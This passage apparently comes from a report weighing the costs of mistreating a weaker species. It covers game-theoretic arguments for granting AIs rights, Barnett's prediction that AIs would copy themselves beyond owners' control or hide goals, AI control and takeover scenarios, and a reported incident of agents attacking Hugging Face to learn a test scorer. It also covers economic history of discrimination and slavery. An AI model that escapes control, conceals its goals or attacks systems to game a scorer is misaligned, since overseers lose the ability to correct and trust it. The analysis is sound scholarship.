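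This last part of the argument assumes that the giver loses as much from a protection as the receiver gains. With some protections, the giver loses much less. Storing a copy of a retired AI takes up a little of its owner's disk space, and a mining company could fence off a Neanderthal burial ground for almost nothing. If AIs gained 1,500 from a protection and humans lost only 200, the version with 3,999 would have a peaceful outcome after all, with 1,500 for the AIs and 3,799 for humans. So the model gives a good reason to doubt acts of mercy that require a large sacrifice, but a weaker reason to doubt those that require little.

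### How trade changes the sums

A contract in which humans and AIs agreed not to destroy each other would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it if either side broke it. Courts can enforce everyday contracts, though. Suppose a seller values some goods at 1 and a buyer values them at 6. If they trade at a price of 3, each ends up with 3. Without a court, either can cheat and get 5 while the other gets nothing, so they do not trade, and each is left with 1. If a court makes cheats pay damages, cheating an honest partner yields only 2, and both do best by keeping their word.

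Salib and Goldstein want AIs to be able to make such contracts, for instance to design a vaccine in return for computing time. The AIs would also need property rights, because otherwise their owners could take whatever they earned. And they would need the right to sue for injury, because otherwise people could back every offer with a threat. Corporations already have these private-law rights.

One trade earns each side only 3, while an attack on a peaceful opponent earns the attacker 5,000. But an attack can happen only once, while trade can continue, so after 1,667 rounds each side has earned more than 5,000 from trade. Their combined total is then over 10,000, compared with 6,000 if they had ignored each other. The total grows because trade creates new value, whereas protection from harm mostly moves existing value from one side to the other.

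This calculation makes peace look easier than it is. Under the game's rules, an attacker finishes with 5,000 in total, whatever it earned before, but a real attacker would keep much of its earlier profit and add the loot. In the short version of the game in the article's appendix, trade earns 4 a round and a lone attack earns 10, so three rounds of trade beat an attack by 12 to 10. But a party that traded for two rounds, kept its 8 and attacked in the third would have 18. Its partner, foreseeing this, would attack in the second round, and by the same reasoning each would want to attack in the first. Because only future trade counts against the gain from attacking, peace lasts only if each side always expects at least 1,667 more rounds. The article acknowledges in a footnote that peace requires a game with no fixed end.

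Salib and Goldstein also leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than earlier ones. They say that including it would generally just mean more rounds, but this is true only if the discount is tiny. If each round counts for 1% less than the one before, an endless series of 3s is worth only 300 today, and no number of rounds will bring it to 5,000. Reaching 5,000 requires each round to count for at least 99.94% of the previous one. Peace is therefore more secure when trade is frequent, because partners who trade every day can meet this condition even if they value next year's gains at only about 80% of this year's, while partners who trade once a year would have to value them at 99.94% or more.

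Even with all these rights, war remains possible. Each side does best to trade if it expects the other to trade, and to attack if it expects an attack. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting rights early, while AIs are still weak, would help AIs expect peace. Humans would be giving up profits they could have taken by force, which is more convincing than a declaration of goodwill.

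There is evidence that trade calms conflicts between human groups. Religious violence is less common today in Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A review of research on trade and war found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as linking it to conflict. Of these, the experiment is the best evidence that trade is a cause, since neighbours may trade more because they are already at peace. But all of these people belonged to one species, and few of them could have hoped to destroy the other side and keep everything it owned.

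### A condition for peace

This example uses invented numbers to show the effects and limits of patience. Humans and an equally capable species trade, and each side gains R in every period. A side that attacks successfully gains T in that period and V in every later period from the land and tools it has seized. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is the value today of a unit gained next period.

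- Peace is worth R + dR + d²R + …, which equals R / (1 − d).
- A successful attack is worth T + dV + d²V + …, which equals T + dV / (1 − d).

Multiplying both by (1 − d) shows that peace is at least as good as attack when

R ≥ (1 − d)T + dV

With R at 3, the patience that peace requires depends on the other two numbers:

| First gain from attack (T) | Later gain per period (V) | Smallest d at which peace holds |
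|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 2 | 7/8 |
| 5 | 4 | none below 1 |

In ordinary repeated dealings, a cheat risks retaliation from its partner. A destroyed partner cannot retaliate, so the attacker loses only the future trade. If the attacker can earn 4 a period alone and only 3 as a trading partner, placing more value on future income will not deter it from attacking. The third row shows a different danger, that a partner who grows rich through trade also becomes more tempting to rob.

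The condition has to hold for both sides. Suppose humans could earn only 2 a period after a conquest, but the other species could earn 4. Humans would prefer peace, but they might strike first because they would know that the other species did not.

The calculations so far assume that an attack always succeeds. If it can fail, and failure leaves the attacker with nothing, peace is possible even in the fourth row, where it had looked hopeless. With d at 0.9, the right-hand side of the condition is 4.1, so an attack is worth less than trade if its chance of success is below 3 in 4.1, or about 73%. The potential victims would therefore need only a better than 27% chance of repelling it. Salib and Goldstein similarly argue that a switch that shut down dangerous AI systems only some of the time could still make an attack on humans too risky.

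### Promises when power shifts

War destroys things, so there is usually some division of the spoils that both sides would prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that rational states still go to war partly because a state may be unable to commit itself to a bargain it will later be strong enough to break.

Salib and Goldstein imagine a war between humans and AIs that would destroy 20% of all resources, with each side equally likely to win. Each side can expect to get 40% of the original resources by fighting, so both would do better with any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%. Now suppose the AIs' chance of winning will soon rise to 90%. Fighting will then be worth 72% to them, and they will refuse any settlement that offers less, which leaves humans with at most 28%. Humans can expect 40% if they fight today, so they have a reason to attack before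 the odds change. The AIs may sincerely promise to be generous later, but humans have no way to hold them to it.

Trade can help because it increases total resources, and war would end that trade. If trade added 12 units to an original 100 and war would destroy those 12, the AIs could take 72 and still leave humans with 40. But humans would get 40 only if the AIs gave them the whole surplus, and a larger shift in power would require trade to add more.

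Salib and Goldstein advise against some other rights because they worry about rapid shifts in power. They would not let AIs freely improve themselves, copy themselves or keep their activities private, since humans might suddenly face a far larger or more capable population. The argument for limiting reproduction is much weaker for a biological species, because a Neanderthal child takes years to raise, while an AI can copy itself in moments. Even where the argument holds, the treatment that makes humans safest may be very different from what people ordinarily call treating another species well.

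### When one side is better at everything

Two sides can gain from trade even when one does every job better than the other. Economists explain this with comparative advantage, which depends on what a worker gives up by doing a job. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, Alice is a tax lawyer who bills 1,000 dollars an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty takes an hour and charges 300 dollars. Alice hires Betty because doing the return herself would cost her 500 dollars in lost billings.

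They apply this to an AI that wants only to find prime numbers. It could repair its own servers better than any human, but it may be short of computer chips and unwilling to use them to pilot repair robots. Humans do not need advanced chips to live, so the AI could give them vaccine formulas in exchange for repairs and keep its chips for mathematics. The argument fails if the AI is short of energy, because humans need energy too, and the AI would do better to take it all and "let humans starve in the dark".

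Comparative advantage shows that trade is better than having nothing to do with each other, but peace requires trade to be better than conquest for the stronger party. The example of Alice and Betty leaves this out because Alice cannot legally rob Betty. Suppose humans are the stronger party and earn 10 dollars a day from each Neanderthal by trading for medicinal plants, while the land that feeds each Neanderthal would yield 40 dollars a day as a mine. Comparative advantage explains why the plant trade is profitable, but it gives a selfish company no reason to leave the Neanderthals on the land.

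Salib and Goldstein accept that trade cannot restrain a sufficiently powerful AI, but they think the AI would have to be very powerful. It would need either to be able to defeat humans using few resources, with almost no risk and without ruining what it wanted to seize, or to have no use for human work. They suggest that humans could keep some bargaining power by threatening to destroy things the AI values, such as the factories that make the best chips. Humans could do without those chips more easily than the AI could.

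### Rights and the loss of human control

Rights to make contracts and own property let their holders grow rich, and wealth can buy weapons, computers and political influence. Humans could therefore suffer a worse defeat after twenty years of peace than in a war today. The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that broad rights for AIs could plausibly contribute to human disempowerment, because they might limit human control over AIs.

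Salib and Goldstein reply that rights make things worse only if the AI starts with moderate power, rights let it gain much more, and the gain is large enough that it no longer fears war or benefits from trade. A weaker AI would remain controllable, and a stronger one would win a war with or without rights. For an AI in between, they think war is practically certain without rights, so at worst rights postpone it.

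The reply depends on the first payoff table being right. If AIs without rights would mostly have stayed peaceful, then granting them rights could turn a small risk into a large one. As safeguards, Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs lose their rights if they use their wealth to become more dangerous, and that they have to disclose what they are doing with their computers. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI towards unchecked power, even if it had not yet hurt anyone. Fines could deter an AI that owns property because it has something to lose. But courts would have to detect the violations, which would be hardest with the most capable systems.

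Humans might also break the bargain. If AIs became very rich, a legislature might want to tax away most of their wealth. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies and immigrants often cannot vote, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless, because doing so would drive away profitable business. The comparison is reasonable while the business remains profitable, but less reassuring when a government needs money and expects little further trade.

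### Freedom, control and current law

Matthew Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with less mathematics. Barnett expects AI agents that can plan and act independently to emerge soon, some with goals of their own. Since humans could modify these agents or shut them down at any time, he predicts that they would seek autonomy, either by copying themselves to computers outside their owners' control or by persuading humans to give them more freedom. He would let them pursue their goals openly within the law, so that they have less reason to deceive anyone. He presents this as an alternative to relying on "AI control", a research programme that aims to stop such AIs from gaining independence.

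Salib and Goldstein focus mainly on the relative value of war and trade, while Barnett focuses mainly on honesty. An AI that reveals an unwanted goal today may lose the chance to pursue it, so it has a reason to hide the goal. *AI welfare vs AI rights* adds that advanced AIs will be more like human adults, whose well-being depends mainly on controlling their own lives and money, than like animals or children, who need protection. All three works prioritize economic freedom over protection from harm.

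Freedom would remove only one motive for deception, the fear of deletion. An AI that hid its goals out of that fear might become honest, but one that hoped to take over later would still have a reason to hide them, and would now have an income. Not every attack begins with a complaint about treatment, either. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July seemed mainly to want to understand how their test's scorer worked.

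Current law offers nothing like what Barnett proposes. According to Salib and Goldstein, a human who makes a deal with an AI can break it without penalty, and the AI's owner can forbid the deal or take the proceeds. Some American states have gone further and ruled out personhood in advance. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed statutes that deny it to both AI and nonhuman animals. Whether a Neanderthal could own property in Idaho might therefore depend on whether a judge read "human" as meaning only *Homo sapiens*.

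### Is concern for AI welfare itself a risk?

Some writers think humans endanger themselves merely by taking an AI's interests seriously. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has written a "constitution" describing how they should think and behave. *Sympathy for the model or welfare concerns as takeover risk* objects that this document tells Claude its moral weight is an open question. The paper argues that this amounts to telling Claude it may be selfish and misaligned, and that a model that learns to see itself this way might become so.

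That inference seems too quick. A nurse has her own interests and can still put her patients first, so telling a being that it may matter is not telling it to be selfish. A model trained on such statements might behave differently, but that is a question for experiments.

*AI sentience and welfare misalignment risk* raises a worry that does not depend on how AIs behave. If AIs can have enormous amounts of experience with few resources, people who want to do as much good as possible might spend resources on AIs that they would otherwise have spent on humans. Resources are scarce, and what makes AIs happy may do nothing for people. Treating another species well therefore may not always benefit humanity. This worry applies most strongly to plans to maximise the other species' welfare, and much less to leaving it alone or trading with it.

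*Understand, align, cooperate* argues that many of the best ways to protect AI systems also protect humans, though it accepts that the two aims sometimes conflict. It warns that people who expect a conflict may overlook measures that serve both. Salib and Goldstein think their proposal is one such measure and would present it to voters as a safety policy. They note that humans have rarely granted rights out of kindness when doing so meant giving something up, and that people can let an AI sign contracts without first settling whether it is conscious.

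### Who else might be watching

Humans might also have a selfish reason to treat a weak species well if a stronger third party could find out how they had behaved. The statistician I. J. Good proposed that one should treat one's inferiors as one would wish one's superiors to treat oneself. This can hold as moral advice even if no superiors exist, but it serves self-interest only if a stronger observer, now or later, learns how humans treated the weaker species and treats humans differently because of it. The observer must also approve of restraint, since one that admired conquest would think less of humans for their restraint.

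In the copper valley example, leasing the land cost humans 20 million dollars more than seizing it. If an offended observer would do 100 billion dollars' worth of damage, a 1 in 5,000 chance that seizing the land would offend one is enough to justify the lease. But humans would have to subtract the chance of meeting an observer that despised them for paying. Both chances are guesses, and anyone can justify almost any policy by imagining a large enough punishment.

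In the 1950s, the American lawyer Andrew Haley proposed "metalaw", a set of rules for dealings between all intelligent species. He thought the Golden Rule would be dangerous in space because what humans enjoy might harm aliens, so he proposed treating others as they would wish to be treated. Ernst Fasan, an Austrian lawyer, later developed metalaw into a list of principles, including equal rights for intelligent species, self-determination and a duty to avoid harm.

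Haley's rule requires humans to know what the other species wants, and Fasan's principles will attract aliens only if they reason about law in a roughly human way. Metalaw also has no police. Salib and Goldstein describe a similar problem on Earth, where "realist" scholars hold that states obey international law only as far as they wish to. Metalaw might still help two cautious species work out what each expects of the other, but it gives humans a selfish reason to spare a weak species only if a third party is willing to act on a breach.

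Seth Baum, Jacob Haqq-Misra and Shawn Domagal-Goldman described such a third party in 2011. They sorted imaginable encounters with aliens into those that would benefit humanity, harm it or hardly affect it, but assigned no probabilities to them. In one of the harmful scenarios, aliens who care about life in general see humans ruining their planet and attack them to protect everything else. The aliens might notice the damage from changes in the Earth's atmosphere. The scenario requires an observer that values other species' lives but is willing to kill humans to protect them. Observers could also learn a good deal about coal burning from the atmosphere, but almost nothing about an eviction in one valley. Because light takes time to travel, observers 500 light years away would now be seeing the Earth of the sixteenth century.

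The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers an observer on a far larger scale. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), he suggests that there may be norms based on the preferences or agreements of a "cosmic host". He argues that humans may have both moral and prudential reasons to build superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) that follows these norms. He thinks caring only about humans and other creatures of the Earth might be unwise as well as objectionable, much like caring only about oneself.

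*What can we say about the cosmic host* asks whether the idea is mostly unfalsifiable. It identifies assumptions that need better support, about what superintelligent AIs would want, whether aliens are rational and inclined to expand, and whether very different minds would come to think alike. Even if these assumptions all hold, humans would still have to guess what the norms require toward weaker species. A cosmic host might insist on kindness to them, or care only that humans stay out of the way.

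Observers on Earth require less speculation. Salib and Goldstein cite the legal scholar Robert Ellickson, who found that reputation can keep the peace without much help from law in small, close-knit communities where the same people deal with each other repeatedly. If humans broke their lease with the Neanderthals in one valley, Neanderthals in the next valley could hear of it and refuse to sign one. Future AIs might similarly learn from written records how humans had treated earlier AIs. This would matter even if the future AIs were not enormously powerful, as long as humans wanted something from them. But if humans had honoured a lease only because the Neanderthals had rifles, the AIs would learn little from it about how humans treat the weak.

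## What mistreating minorities cost or earned the societies that did it

Nobody can measure how much willing work and trade humans would lose by mistreating another sapient species, but economists have tried to measure what societies lost or gained by mistreating human minorities. The result depends on whose income they count. An expulsion can ruin the people expelled and shrink the country's output, yet raise the average income of those who stay.

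### Becker and Krueger

The economist Gary Becker concluded in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) that any group that discriminates in the market lowers its own real income as well as the minority's. He treated prejudice as a taste that people pay to indulge, so an employer who avoids hiring minority workers earns less than he could. Becker later recalled that the book had no visible impact for several years because most economists did not consider racial discrimination part of economics (Chicago Booth, *How Gary Becker Saw the Scourge of Discrimination*).

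*Economics of Ethnic Discrimination, Integration, and the Distribution of Income* (Okonkwo, 1972) sets out Becker's model of the whole economy, in which the majority and the minority are like two countries that make the same product from labour and capital. The majority has more capital per worker, so without prejudice it would lend the minority some capital. Capital owners who dislike dealing with the minority lend less.

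Suppose, for example, that the majority owns 12 machines and the minority none, and the two have equally many workers. In each community the first machine adds 12 to output, the second 11, the third 10 and so on. Every machine earns its owner as much as the last one in that community adds, and the workers there keep the rest. Without prejudice, owners lend six machines to the minority, and all 12 earn 7 each. If owners instead want an extra 4 per machine to deal with the minority, they lend only four, which earn 9 each, while the eight at home earn 5 each.

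| Money income | Six machines lent | Four lent | None lent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority owners | 84 | 76 | 12 |
| Majority workers | 15 | 28 | 66 |
| Majority in total | 99 | 104 | 78 |
| Minority | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| Everyone | 114 | 110 | 78 |

When owners lend four machines instead of six, the majority's money income rises from 99 to 104. By Becker's reasoning, this is still a loss, because 16 of the 104 (an extra 4 on each machine) only compensates the owners for contact they dislike. Without that 16, the majority's real income is 88, which is 11 less than before. The owners have lost 24 and the majority's workers have gained 13.

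Krueger (1963) reached a different conclusion in *The Economics of Discrimination*, an article with the same title as Becker's book. As Okonkwo explains it, she compared discrimination to a tariff. A country with enough market power can raise its own income by restricting trade, and a majority might do the same to a minority. Suppose the owners feel no distaste and lend only four machines because a law forbids them to lend more. The majority then has the full 104, with no discomfort to subtract. Four is the most profitable limit for the majority, which would have 102 if it lent three machines and 103 if it lent five. The minority loses 9, the majority gains 5, and the economy loses 4.

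The majority can collect this gain only if it acts together. When four machines are already lent, an owner who secretly lends a fifth earns 8 on it instead of 5. If many owners do this, the scheme collapses. The economist Lester Thurow held a view similar to Krueger's. According to von Furstenberg's *A Model of Optimal Plant Integration in the Presence of Employee Discrimination*, Thurow thought whites acted as a monopoly in supplying capital and as a single buyer of Black labour.

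In Becker's model, competition puts pressure on prejudiced employers because unprejudiced rivals can hire minority workers cheaply. Charles and Guryan (2007), in *Prejudice and The Economics of Discrimination*, argue that the model's main predictions can still hold under long-run competition. They also offer some early evidence for one prediction, that racial wage gaps are larger in American states with more racially integrated workforces.

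Okonkwo finds weaknesses in both theories. Krueger assumed that the minority was too small to gain by restricting trade in return, but Okonkwo found no substantive evidence for this in her article, and the values she chose were only illustrative. Becker assumed that a majority with more capital per worker would always lend it. If the majority's industries needed machines badly enough, it would borrow capital instead, and discrimination would then help its owners of capital and hurt its workers. Okonkwo adds that income is not the same as welfare, since a minority might accept a lower income to have less contact with people who despise it.

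### Workers and employers within the majority

In the last column of the table, the two communities have no dealings with each other. Compared with free exchange, the majority as a whole is much poorer, but its workers are more than four times as rich. If these workers outnumber the owners among voters, they could vote for a policy that impoverishes their own group.

Choy (2024), in *A theory of discriminatory institutions*, examines when a dominant group's workers would favor discriminating against another group. The oppressed group helps these workers by doing jobs that make them more productive, and harms them by competing for land and machines. If the harm is large enough, the workers benefit most from excluding the group completely, which in practice means ethnic cleansing or genocide. If the help is large enough, they prefer to let the group stay but reserve certain jobs for themselves.

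His example of reserved jobs comes from the Alabama steel industry in the 1950s. A riveting team needed a heater, a catcher, a riveter and a bucker, and the four jobs took about the same skill. The bucker was always Black and the other three were always white. All-Black teams would have competed with all-white ones, but on a mixed team the white workers could not rivet without the Black worker. In his model, once the dominant group has reserved its jobs, its wages rise as the oppressed group grows.

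Choy also predicts harsher discrimination where labour is plentiful relative to land and capital. Where labour is scarce, reserving jobs brings less benefit, and a free labour market may be better than paying to enforce the rules. He notes that white South Africa at various times proposed or adopted all three policies: expulsion, reserved jobs and free labour markets. This shows the model can describe a real country, but it is weaker evidence than a test on cases he did not have in mind when he built it.

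Michael Reich disagrees that white workers gain. In *The Economics of Racism* (1974), he argues that racism harms most workers, whatever their race. He and Choy could each be right about different places, because some workers can exclude rivals by law while others need those rivals to join a strike.

### Talent kept out of the best jobs

Sandra Day O'Connor, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, graduated third in her class from Stanford Law School in 1952, but the only job she could get was as a legal secretary. *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth* (Hsieh, Hurst and colleagues, 2019) estimates what the United States lost by wasting talent this way. White men made up 94% of American doctors and lawyers in 1960 and 62% in 2010.

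In their model, everyone is born with different talents for different jobs and chooses the job that offers the most, given the barriers they face. Some barriers, such as poor schooling or colleges that reject women, stop people acquiring skills, and others reduce their pay for the same work. The main version assumes that white men, women and Black men are born with the same range of talents, so if few women become lawyers, either something is stopping them or they dislike the work. If dislike were the reason, employers would have had to pay women lawyers unusually well, and the wage data show no sign of this. To separate the two kinds of barrier, the team follows each generation over its career. Bad schooling holds people back for life, while a change in pay discrimination affects workers of every age at once.

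They then calculate how much output would have grown if the barriers had stayed as they were in 1960. In their main estimate, falling barriers account for 41.5% of the growth in market output per person between 1960 and 2010, mostly through better access to education and training. Across all their estimates, the share ranges from roughly 20% to 40%.

The figure depends heavily on why people choose their jobs. If they chose only by preference and were equally good at every job, falling barriers would explain 5.6% of growth, or about 20% when combined with changes in social norms. The team's data suggest that talent matters more than preference, so the 5.6% figure is unlikely. Some of the measured growth came from women moving into paid jobs from unpaid work at home, which market output excludes. When the calculation includes work at home, the share of growth explained by falling barriers drops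 to about a third.

These results fit Krueger's theory better than Becker's in one respect. Hsieh and colleagues find that white men's wages were 11% lower than they would have been if the barriers had remained, because women and Black men competed with them for skilled jobs. So discrimination had made the country poorer while raising white men's wages. But wages are a poor measure of white men's living standards, since many shared a household with a woman who now earned more.

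The 41.5% is also a misleading measure of the cost of mistreating a minority, because white women alone account for 33.8 percentage points of it, compared with 3.7 for Black women and 1.2 for Black men. The team attributes white women's larger share mainly to their numbers. Neanderthals in a single valley would be a smaller group than any of these, and would not usually share a household with the humans who kept them out of work. Excluding them from work could ruin their lives without noticeably changing national output.

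### German firms without their Jewish managers

A small minority can matter more if its members hold important positions. In the early 1930s, Jews were 0.8% of the German population, but people of Jewish origin held 15.8% of senior management positions in companies listed on the Berlin Stock Exchange. After the Nazis took power in January 1933, firms began forcing these managers out, although no law explicitly required private companies to do so before 1938. About a third were gone by the end of 1933 and almost all by 1938.

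*Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance* (Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger, 2021) uses data on 655 listed firms and some 30,000 management positions to compare firms that employed Jewish managers in 1932 with firms that did not. At the average firm in the first group, 22% of managers were Jewish. Its share price fell by about 10% relative to the other firms and had not recovered by 1943, when the data end. Dividends fell by about 7.5%, and the annual return on assets fell by 4.1 percentage points.

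The effect probably did not come from the Nazis damaging these firms in some other way, such as by denying them contracts, because it was still large among firms that the government favoured. It also did not change when the researchers allowed for large Jewish shareholders or boycotts of shops. Shares in firms that the public saw as Jewish also followed a different pattern, falling only after 1935 and recovering by 1943, once non-Jews had taken the firms over.

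The damage depended on what the lost managers had contributed, which is the most useful finding for other cases. Share prices fell only at firms where Jewish managers had made up much of the university-educated management or had provided many of the connections to other companies. Firms that lost mainly experienced managers did not suffer, apparently because they could replace experience but not education and contacts.

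Huber and colleagues estimate that the expulsions reduced the total value of firms listed in Berlin by 1.8% of Germany's gross national product. This was a one-time fall in company value, measured against a single year's output, not a yearly loss of income. The estimate leaves out unlisted firms and the Jews whom the Nazis drove out of courts, hospitals and universities. Waldinger had studied the loss of Jewish scientists from universities in earlier work. Some non-Jewish Germans gained the managers' jobs or took over Jewish businesses, but their gains were mostly transfers from the victims, whose losses were far greater than share prices can measure.

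### Slavery at home

When the French travellers Alexis de Tocqueville and Gustave de Beaumont visited the United States in 1831–32, they found free Ohio more industrious than the slave state of Kentucky, across the river on similar land. Bleakley and Rhode (2024), in *The Economic Effects of American Slavery*, repeat the comparison with census data along the border between free and slave states, from New Jersey to Iowa. They concentrate on land because free workers can leave a place they dislike and owners can take their money or slaves elsewhere, but land cannot move, so it loses value where it is unattractive.

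In 1860, the slave side of the border had almost 6 slaves per thousand acres but about 40 fewer white people than the free side. Its total population was almost 50% lower, and its farms were worth less, but free workers earned higher wages there. Cheap land and high wages should have drawn settlers across the border, so Bleakley and Rhode infer that free people disliked living and working in a slave society. Nearly all the groups of migrants they could identify, even people born in slave states, were more likely to settle on the free side. The differences between the two sides remained after they allowed for soil, climate and access to rivers, and did not appear at state borders where both sides had slavery.

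The slave states' share of the American population also fell. According to figures Bleakley and Rhode presented in 2025, states south of the Mason–Dixon line, the traditional boundary between North and South, had half the population in 1790. By 1860 the slave states had 38%.

Slavery could still enrich slaveholders while lowering the value of their neighbours' farms. The price of an average slave rose from 377 dollars in 1850 to 778 dollars in 1860, and at the later price the country's roughly 3.9 million slaves were worth about 3 billion dollars to their owners. None of these figures includes what the slaves lost. They also don't measure the loss to the whole country, because a family that chose Ohio over Kentucky still lived in the United States.

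Joseph Francis disputes the findings. In *P-Values on the Free-Slave State Border*, he reports that he could not reproduce the claim that slavery reduced rural population density throughout 1790–1860. He finds a statistically significant effect only from 1840, and suggests that slavery may have helped the South expand westward. His later paper, *Did Slavery Impede the Growth of American Capitalism?*, finds that farm values in the slave states fell relative to the national average after abolition. He argues that slavery promoted growth by supplying cheap labour to areas where white Americans preferred not to settle.

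The fall after abolition is hard to interpret because the South had also just lost a destructive war. Francis's replication still finds fewer people on the slave side in the last two decades before the war. Slavery probably came to discourage free settlement near the border, but its effect on American growth as a whole is an open question.

### Slavery overseas

Most of the slaves whose labour enriched Britons lived across the Atlantic, so Britain could receive the profits without having a slave society at home to put off free workers. *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution* (Heblich, Redding and Voth, 2022) uses records of compensation paid to slaveholders to work out how much slavery wealth each part of Britain had. Areas with many slaveholders and areas with few had similar levels of economic activity before slaveholding expanded from the 1640s.

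Rich areas might simply have produced more people who could afford to buy slaves, so Heblich and colleagues use the weather at sea, which killed more captives on some crossings than on others. These deaths changed how much wealth Britons drew from slavery for reasons unrelated to the economies of their home districts. Places that gained more slavery wealth in this way had a smaller share of workers in farming, a larger share in manufacturing, more cotton mills and higher property values.

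The team then uses a model to estimate the effect on the whole country. In the model, slavery wealth raised Britain's total income by about as much as a decade of economic growth, and raised local income by more than 40% in the places most involved in slavery.

Other economic historians have found a much smaller role for slavery. They argue that the slave trade was no more profitable than other business and that its profits were small compared with the British economy, according to VoxEU's *Slavery and British Industrial Revolution*. But plantations also made money, so the slave trade's profits were only part of the wealth from slavery. Heblich and colleagues' local evidence is new and fairly strong. Their national figure is less certain because it depends on the model, and the *Review of Economic Studies* has asked them to revise the paper.

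Slavery benefited Britain but harmed African societies and their economies, and Heblich and colleagues cite a large body of research measuring that harm. British investors could ignore the harm because it happened to people in another economy. Britain's gain also lasted, since a cotton mill built with slavery money could keep running after Parliament freed the slaves.

### Expelling farmers

Spain began expelling the Moriscos, the descendants of Muslims who had converted to Christianity, in 1609. About 120,000 of them lived in the Kingdom of Valencia. Chaney and Hornbeck (2016), in *Economic dynamics in the Malthusian era*, find that former Morisco districts lost much of their population and produced less in total but more per person.

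The usual explanation is that the land stayed when the people left. When land is fixed, each additional person adds to output, but less than the person before (Parman 2018, *American Economic History*). Suppose 100 farmers grow 1,000 sacks of grain. If 40 of them leave, the other 60 might grow 720 sacks. The district loses 280 sacks, but the harvest per person rises from 10 sacks to 12.

Theories that follow Thomas Malthus predict that this advantage will disappear, because better-fed people have more surviving children and the land fills up again. Chaney and Hornbeck find that this took far longer than expected in the former Morisco districts, where population and output per person did not return to normal for up to 177 years, until 1786. They suggest that extractive institutions, which take much of what farmers produce, and cultural differences may have slowed the recovery.

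Higher output per person does not prove that the Christians of Valencia became richer. If the Moriscos had been poorer than their neighbours, expelling them would have raised the average even if no Christian earned any more. Landowners who lived on rents could also have lost money as total output fell. Ardit (2009), in *The expulsion of the Moriscos from the Catalan Countries*, describes a long dispute between historians sympathetic to the Moriscos and those hostile to them. The sympathetic historians argued that losing a very active minority seriously held back the development of capitalism. The rise in farm output per person does not refute this argument, because farm output per person can rise even where trade and industry fail to develop.

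### When the majority lost

Majorities seem to have lost most when their victims had scarce skills, could not easily be replaced, and worked in the same economy. The German case meets all three conditions. Jewish managers had education and business contacts that few others had, and their firms could not find adequate replacements. Dismissing them directly reduced the profits of companies that other Germans owned.

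How scarce a skill is depends on who else is available to do the work. Spain could find farmers to work the Moriscos' land, though slowly, and until 1807 British planters could buy more slaves to replace those who died. An owner who can replace his victims cheaply has little financial reason to keep them alive or teach them anything.

How much a society loses by mistreating people also depends on where its victims work. Slavery in Kentucky seems to have kept away free settlers who would have raised the value of land there. Slavery in Jamaica may have kept away free settlers too, but that did not reduce property values in the British towns where the profits went.

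These conditions come from comparing a few very different cases, and no study has varied them one at a time. Even when they hold, some of the majority may still benefit from the mistreatment. American women were in the same economy as white men, and many had skills the country was wasting, yet keeping them out of the professions raised white men's wages.

Humans would therefore probably lose by driving out Neanderthals who advised drug companies on medicinal plants and shared knowledge that nobody else had. Humans would lose much less if they wanted only the copper beneath the valley and the Neanderthals living there kept to themselves.

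## Political and moral damage to societies that mistreat minorities

A majority that mistreats a minority may lose some of its own freedom or become crueler to everyone, even if the mistreatment costs it no money. The first harm is to institutions and the second is to character, and either can occur without the other. A government may censor letters to keep a minority down while its citizens remain as kind as before, and a slaveholder may beat his own children because he is used to beating slaves, even if the law hasn't changed. Statutes and court records document the damage to institutions, but the evidence for damage to character comes mostly from people who believed they had witnessed it.

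### Masters and their children

In Query XVIII of *Notes on the State of Virginia* (1787), Thomas Jefferson describes how slaveholders taught their children to be tyrants. A child watches a parent rage at a slave, then copies the rage with smaller slaves. Jefferson thought only a "prodigy" could grow up this way with good morals. He also feared for the freedom of white Virginians. In his view, liberty was secure only while people believed it was a gift from God, and slavery destroyed that belief.

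Jefferson owned more than 600 people over his lifetime, so he knew slavery firsthand and was admitting something discreditable about his own class and perhaps about himself. But he describes cruelty only to slaves. He mentions no planter who became harsher to white neighbours, and he does not compare Virginian children with children raised where slavery was rare. His judgement was also unreliable. He made deeply prejudiced remarks about Black people in *Query XIV* of the same book, and he believed that the spirit of the master was already "abating", although the number of slaves kept growing until the Civil War.

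Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and became a leading abolitionist, describes in *Narrative of the Life of Frederick Douglass* (1845) how slaveholding changed Sophia Auld. He was about eight when he went to live with her and her husband, Hugh, in Baltimore. He remembers her as kind and tender-hearted. At first she treated him as she thought one human being should treat another, and she began teaching him to read. Hugh stopped the lessons. With some practice in what Douglass calls "irresponsible power", she became harsh, and nothing angered her more than seeing him with a newspaper. He concludes, "Slavery proved as injurious to her as it did to me."

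The scholarly edition of Douglass dates his first stay with the Aulds to 1826–33, so he had years to observe Sophia Auld. He was also writing to win readers for abolition, and the contrast between her early kindness and later cruelty suited his argument. Even if the portrait is accurate, it is unclear what changed her. Power may have made her cruel, or she may have been obeying her husband, who told her that teaching slaves was dangerous. Douglass says she also lost her general compassion for people in need, which would mean the harm spread beyond her treatment of slaves, but the details he gives are about her treatment of him.

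The accounts of Jefferson and Douglass are good evidence that power over slaves made some people crueler to slaves, but weak evidence that it made them crueler to anyone else. White Southerners did kill one another more often than white Northerners, as Jefferson's account might suggest. But the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen attributed this to a "culture of honour" that herding families had brought from the edges of Britain, and reported that killings by whites were more common in herding country than in the lowlands where plantations had flourished. Other researchers have disputed that comparison, so the cause remains uncertain.

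### From the colonies to Europe

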